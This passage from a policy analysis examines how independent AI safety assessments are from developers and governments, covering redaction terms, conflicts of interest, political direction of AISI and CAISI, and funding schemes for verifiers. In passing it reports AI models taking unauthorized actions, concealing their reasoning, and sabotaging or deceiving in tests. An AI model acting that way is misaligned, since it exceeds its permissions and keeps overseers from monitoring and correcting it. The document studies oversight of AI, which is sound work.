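OpenAI's terms are stricter. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI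 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he welcomed the programme because it was voluntary.

The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version and can hear disputes about redactions.

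Apollo Research negotiated somewhat different terms for its six staff. According to Apollo's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

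| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can have removed | certain sensitive findings | confidential information, including evidence | intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | no veto | staff statements need confirmation | nothing on internal-only models |
| What the assessor can disclose about the limits | that most of the key evidence was redacted | how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether redactions affected its conclusions |

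The right in the table's last row, to explain the conditions and limits of the work, may matter most. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot. It proved useful within three weeks, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Other researchers warned that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Outsiders cannot yet judge who is right, but they know about the disagreement before the report comes out and can read the report with that in mind.

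Neither AISI nor CAISI has published terms as detailed as Transluce's, although both had tested models for much longer. They could close most of this gap without revealing company secrets by attaching a short statement to each result. The statement would list the access the institute requested and received, when the developer saw the draft, and how many passages the developer asked the institute to remove.

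## Independence from developers and from governments

A statement of the access an institute had and the redactions to its report would show readers how a company had affected a result, but not whether the institute had held back by its own choice. Its staff may want access to the company's next model, or a job there, and ministers may have plans that an unwelcome finding would disrupt. An institute free of these pressures can still use tests that someone else wrote.

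These forms of dependence do not always go together, as three of the checks in earlier sections show.

| Check | Could the developer have prevented it? | What the government had at stake | Where the tests came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks | yes, by refusing access | good relations with American AI companies | AISI's own scenarios |
| AISI on Claude models and sabotage | yes, for the unreleased models | the same | AISI's own scenarios, run with Anthropic's tools |
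| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | no, because anyone can download it | the standing of American AI | a mixture, including one test from OpenAI |

### Ties to the companies

AISI needs access to each developer's next model, so a company could punish a critical report by withholding that model without saying why. Two events in 2026 come close to testing this. In August AISI disclosed unauthorised actions by models in its July tests, and eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* named Anthropic and OpenAI in its headline, which was probably unwelcome to both companies. Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. In September AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI still let it test the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the safeguards off.

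OpenAI evidently did not retaliate. American pressure explains Anthropic's decision better than resentment does, so neither case shows a company punishing AISI. But staff writing a report cannot know how the company will react, and worry alone could lead them to soften their wording.

Many of the testers used to work for AI developers. AISI describes its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as a former head of OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and some of its more than 100 technical staff come from industry. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. People also move from the institutes to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, later joined Anthropic.

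Shareholdings are the easiest conflict of interest to deal with, and Britain has published one detailed example. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out what AISI's first chair, a technology investor, agreed to do. Hogarth sold his holdings in Anthropic and two other AI companies within the institute's scope at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened to the companies afterwards. He arranged to make no personal gain from a fourth company, Stability AI. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had invested in, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside businesses.

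Comparable details for the people who run the tests are hard to find. DSIT's *Response* (2024) released only part of the information requested about two other advisers, Matt Clifford and Saul Klein, who held shares in the AI firm Faculty. Under general rules, British officials may need permission to take certain outside jobs for up to two years after they leave, and American law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job.

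No rule can fix an outlook that evaluators and developers share. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology who found "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and AI company staff, and feared a "monoculture" of ideas about risk. Honest people with the same training may overlook the same danger. If an institute's hacking specialists trained alongside the company's, both groups may well agree that 40 code-breaking puzzles are a sensible test without asking a burglar-alarm engineer or a hospital's IT manager.

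The White House dealt with one such tie much more crudely in April 2026, when it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as head of CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Burns's former job could have been a real conflict of interest when CAISI tested Claude, but officials usually resolve such conflicts by selling their shares and letting a deputy handle that company. Removing him made CAISI more dependent on the White House and did little to reduce its dependence on the industry.

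The institutes also do research with the companies they test. Under the December 2025 agreement, Google DeepMind shares models, data and ideas with AISI, and Isaac and Larter mention earlier joint work with AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic on monitoring a model's written reasoning. Developers now rely on such monitoring in their safety claims, so AISI has to judge a method that it helped to promote. Even so, AISI has examined the limits of monitoring in *Loss of oversight*, a May 2026 technical report on how AI systems may become harder to monitor.

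Microsoft's May 2026 agreements with both institutes are also mostly about methods. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company promises to develop "shared frameworks, datasets, and workflows" with CAISI. Its work with AISI covers ways to evaluate dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them.

Some of the help is money. In February 2026 OpenAI pledged about £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research into keeping AI systems under human control, and Microsoft added more, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). OpenAI's pledge was about a fifth of the project's total of more than £27 million. The project pays for 60 research projects in eight countries. AISI's testing has a separate budget of tens of millions of pounds a year, so OpenAI's contribution gives it little direct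 leverage over the testers, though AISI would probably prefer not to lose the money.

The companies and the institutes defend these ties by arguing that nobody can test a frontier model well without them. Microsoft says that governments have the national security expertise and companies have the experience of building and running the systems. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* calls "sustained two-way collaboration" essential. Some evidence supports this view. Transformer observed that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI, which has close ties to the companies, and none found by CAISI. But AISI also has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, which may explain the difference just as well.

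Safety institutes have a much stronger case for hiring people from the companies and talking to their engineers than for taking the companies' money. An outsider who does not know how a model works will test it badly. But AISI could still award research grants without OpenAI's £5.6 million, though fewer of them.

The best reply to the charge of capture is that AISI has published reports that made its partners look worse, on Mythos Preview's concealed reasoning, Mythos 5's attacks and GPT-6 Astra. These reports don't show how often AISI has chosen not to publish bad news about a company it works with.

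### Whose tests the institutes use

AISI built its sabotage tests on Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. It ran the models inside Claude Code, another Anthropic product, but wrote the scenarios itself and added its own software. Anyone can inspect Petri's code, so a deliberate bias towards Claude would be hard to hide. An accidental bias is more likely, because Claude models may be better suited to Claude Code than rival models are. All four models in the study were Claude models, so such a bias could not have affected the comparison between them, but it would matter if AISI compared Claude with GPT in the same setting.

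Borrowing a developer's test questions is riskier than borrowing its software, because the developer could have trained its models for questions of that kind. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on FrontierScience, a set of science problems that OpenAI developed. The test might favour OpenAI's models even if no one intended it, but the scores show little sign of this. GPT-5.5 got 79%, and V4 Pro got 74%, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6.

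The shared datasets that Microsoft and CAISI plan could raise the same problem. Suppose they write 200 tasks together, and Microsoft's next model solves 60% of them while a rival model solves 45%. Part of the 15-point lead might come from Microsoft's engineers knowing what the tasks looked like. CAISI could measure this by writing another 100 tasks of the same kind without Microsoft. If Microsoft's model led by only 5 points on those, about 10 points of its lead on the shared tasks would have come from familiarity.

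Developers also supply test settings, and using them can make a test fairer. CAISI ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommended, including its system prompt, so DeepSeek could not blame a low score on CAISI's choices. Similarly, AISI used OpenAI's list of forbidden requests when it attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards, so OpenAI could not object that AISI had chosen the wrong requests. If the attack had failed, though, the list would have been weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because OpenAI might have left out the requests its filters handled worst.

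### Direction from ministers and the White House

In February 2025, ministers replaced "safety" with "security" in AISI's name and signed their memorandum with Anthropic on the same day. The new remit left out bias and discrimination, so ministers rather than AISI's staff decided that the institute would not check developers' claims on those subjects. AISI's work is still broader than its new name suggests, since it studies how AI might manipulate people, and its research with Microsoft will look at how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations.

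Ministers also want economic and scientific benefits from the companies. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) covers both economic opportunities and security, and the UK government announced it largely as a boost to science and new medicines. A minister who has just celebrated such a deal would not welcome a finding by the same department that the company's latest model is dangerous. AISI's most prominent critical reports in 2026 concerned Anthropic and OpenAI. That may be due to chance or to which models misbehaved, but Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is the developer whose success matters most to Britain.

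Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an "honest broker" in technical disputes between the two AI superpowers because it belongs to neither. That role is harder because AISI depends on American models and on the White House's consent to test them.

CAISI has been much less stable. Its parent, the Commerce Department, exists to promote economic growth, and CAISI is meant to be both industry's main point of contact and its tester. After Burns's removal, Chris Fall ran the centre for three months, then resigned in July 2026. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In May, the Commerce Department had removed the part of its website that described the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why.

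In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the administration put the president's new order on AI into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to the Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed sources. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 on 8 July and Kimi K3, a joint assessment, on 23 July. Either the instruction never covered foreign models or officials made exceptions for them. In both cases, the government told Americans about the weaknesses of Chinese models while keeping its findings on American ones private.

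Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details of the administration's unreleased framework for testing new models. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warned that this secrecy could lead to abuse and cronyism. It also asked whether a company that made a false safety claim but still got the government's approval would remain liable for the damage. If approval removed that liability, a government check could leave the public worse off than no check.

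By November CAISI officials were reporting informally to a White House office, and ABC News described critics' fears that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others saw a benefit, because an office closer to the president could win more attention and money. CAISI has little of either, with a budget of $10 million a year, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money. The request is probably sincere, since a competent government tester can reassure customers, but a tester that owes part of its budget to lobbying by a company it tests has a new reason to avoid criticising that company.

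Congress could reduce the White House's control over CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. It would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. A statute would make it harder to abolish the centre or take away its duties, though the president's appointees would still run it. If the law also required CAISI to publish its results by a fixed date, officials could not quietly order another pause.

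### The evaluations of Chinese models

A government that wants its own companies to outcompete foreign ones has an interest in finding foreign models inferior. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are a good test of whether this interest affects the results, because outsiders can download the same models and test them.

Ministers' language gives reason to question the institutes' independence from governments. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in autumn 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", MeriTalk reported. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, quoted his warning that relying on such models was "dangerous and shortsighted". But a boastful press statement does not make a measurement wrong, and CAISI later found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheap to run, which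 did not support Lutnick's case.

CAISI disclosed much of what an outsider would need to repeat its work on V4 Pro, including the names of the nine tests, the standard agent software from AISI's Inspect, and the token limits. The limit for hacking was 1 million "weighted" tokens per task, which counts some kinds of token for less than others. CAISI also acknowledged that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, software and token limits.

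The gap between V4 Pro and the American models depends heavily on the tests that are hardest to repeat. CAISI gave equal weight to its five subjects and to each test within a subject, and may have weighted the nine tests it ran on V4 Pro the same way.

| Test | Weight | V4 Pro compared with Claude Opus 4.6 | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 14 points behind | partly; CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of tasks |
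| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 20% | 17 points behind | no |
| PortBench | 10% | 16 points behind | no |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 10% | 5 points behind | yes |
| two science tests | 20% | between 1 behind and 2 ahead | yes |
| three mathematics tests | 20% | 1 to 5 points ahead | yes |

An outsider who reran every test that can be repeated would find the two models nearly equal, which is roughly what DeepSeek claimed. Almost all the evidence that DeepSeek exaggerated comes from tests that make up half the weight, and tests that outsiders cannot see make up 30% of the total. CAISI had a good reason to keep PortBench private, because a developer cannot train its model on questions it has never seen. But a reader who distrusts the American government has no way to check those scores.

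Nobody seems to have published a rerun that contradicts CAISI's scores, but this is only mildly reassuring because outsiders lack so much of the method. AISI's agreement with CAISI about GLM-5.2's hacking ability is better support. Britain is a close American ally, so agreement from a third institute with less interest in the outcome, such as Singapore's, would be more persuasive. CAISI could lend that institute PortBench under a confidentiality agreement and publish whatever score the institute got.

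The political complaints have been about what CAISI left out. The president's AI Action Plan told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and propaganda. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reported CAISI's 2025 finding that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives four times as often as American ones. That December, NIST gave Kimi K2 Thinking a "CCP alignment score". In August 2026 Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the CCP, asked Lutnick why the latest published evaluations no longer included such results.

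These tests are the most open to political influence because someone has to decide which narratives are inaccurate. CAISI scored American models on the same questions, but all the questions concerned Chinese propaganda, so an American model had little chance to do badly. A fairer test would also include questions on subjects where Washington has a preferred story, but neither institute's government has asked for such a test. The instruction to start these tests was public, but Khanna had to write to Lutnick to ask why the results had stopped appearing.

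### Licensed verifiers and paid auditors

Private checkers would escape much of this pressure from ministers, but an auditor hired and paid by the developer depends on the developer even more than AISI does. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could try another agency if the first refused a top rating, so risky mortgage debt received top ratings.

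A developer that shops around for auditors can get a misleading result even if every auditor is honest. If each auditor had a one in five chance of missing a serious flaw in a model, and their mistakes were independent, a developer that hired five auditors and published only the most favourable report would have a 67% chance of getting a clean report (1 − 0.8^5). Illinois's law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers, but it names no body to decide which auditors qualify.

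Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a fund, and that a separately governed administrator choose the verifier and pay it for completed work, whatever the result. Verifiers could not sell advice to the companies they check. The fund would keep a reserve for replication that neither the companies nor the original verifier could block, which no government institute has promised. A developer could not pass by withholding information, because the verifier could report that the evidence was insufficient.

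The scheme makes verifiers dependent on whoever grants their licences, since an official who can revoke a verifier's licence has as much influence over it as a paying client. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body need not be part of the government. They also insist that it should not test models itself, because it would then be judging its competitors. The American discussion draft would break that rule if CAISI kept its own testing programme while licensing the verifiers. The draft would also protect verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so carelessness would carry little legal risk.

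Companies might still influence what verifiers check. Kalkar and colleagues describe a bill that Anthropic has suggested to Congress, under which the government could act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even a verifier with complete financial independence would report nothing about smaller harms if the law did not require it to check for them. The few qualified evaluators would also remain as close to the companies as they are now.

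| Checker | Who pays | What it removes | What remains or is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| government institute | mostly taxpayers | the need for the developer's fees | the developer's permission and ministers' wishes |
| auditor hired by the developer | the developer | ministers' wishes | the hope of repeat business |
| licensed verifier with a pooled fund | developers, through compulsory fees | the developer's choice of checker | the power of the licensing body |
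| drug regulator | taxpayers and company fees | the developer's power to refuse | ministers' wishes and industry's influence on fees |

### How drug regulators check a company's trials

A drug company designs and pays for its own clinical trials, much as an AI developer runs its own safety tests. To sell the drug in the United States, it has to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) data on individual patients. The agency's statisticians can repeat the company's analysis and try others, for example by counting dropouts as treatment failures. Its inspectors can also visit hospitals to compare the submitted data with the original records. In the terms used for AI checks, this is a re-analysis, because the FDA seldom runs its own trials.

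The FDA has several protections that the AI institutes lack. A company that refuses to hand over its data cannot sell the drug, so the agency doesn't depend on the company's goodwill to get it. The company normally has to state before a trial starts what it will measure, which makes it harder to report only the flattering results. Many FDA staff are barred from owning shares in the companies they regulate. The agency also publishes its reviewers' reports on most new drugs it approves, so outsiders can see where the reviewers disagreed with the company.

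Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's review of their own trials since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, as Kalkar and colleagues note. The fees are compulsory, and the FDA doesn't refund them if it rejects a drug, so no single company can buy approval. The industry as a whole has more influence, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years and the FDA negotiates its targets for review times with the companies beforehand. Political appointees also lead the agency. Rost nevertheless rated its regulation of AI medical devices "strong" on accountability, partly because the agency can order recalls and withdraw permission to sell a product.

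Copying the whole system would be difficult. The FDA's standard target for reviewing a new drug is ten months, while Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading lab's models at about two months. A drug's chemistry also stays the same after approval, whereas a developer can change a model or its filters overnight. The re-analysis would be much easier to copy. If the law required the fictional company to keep records of all its test runs, including abandoned ones, and give them to AISI on request, the institute's staff could rescore the 400 hacking attempts in days, without waiting for access to the model.
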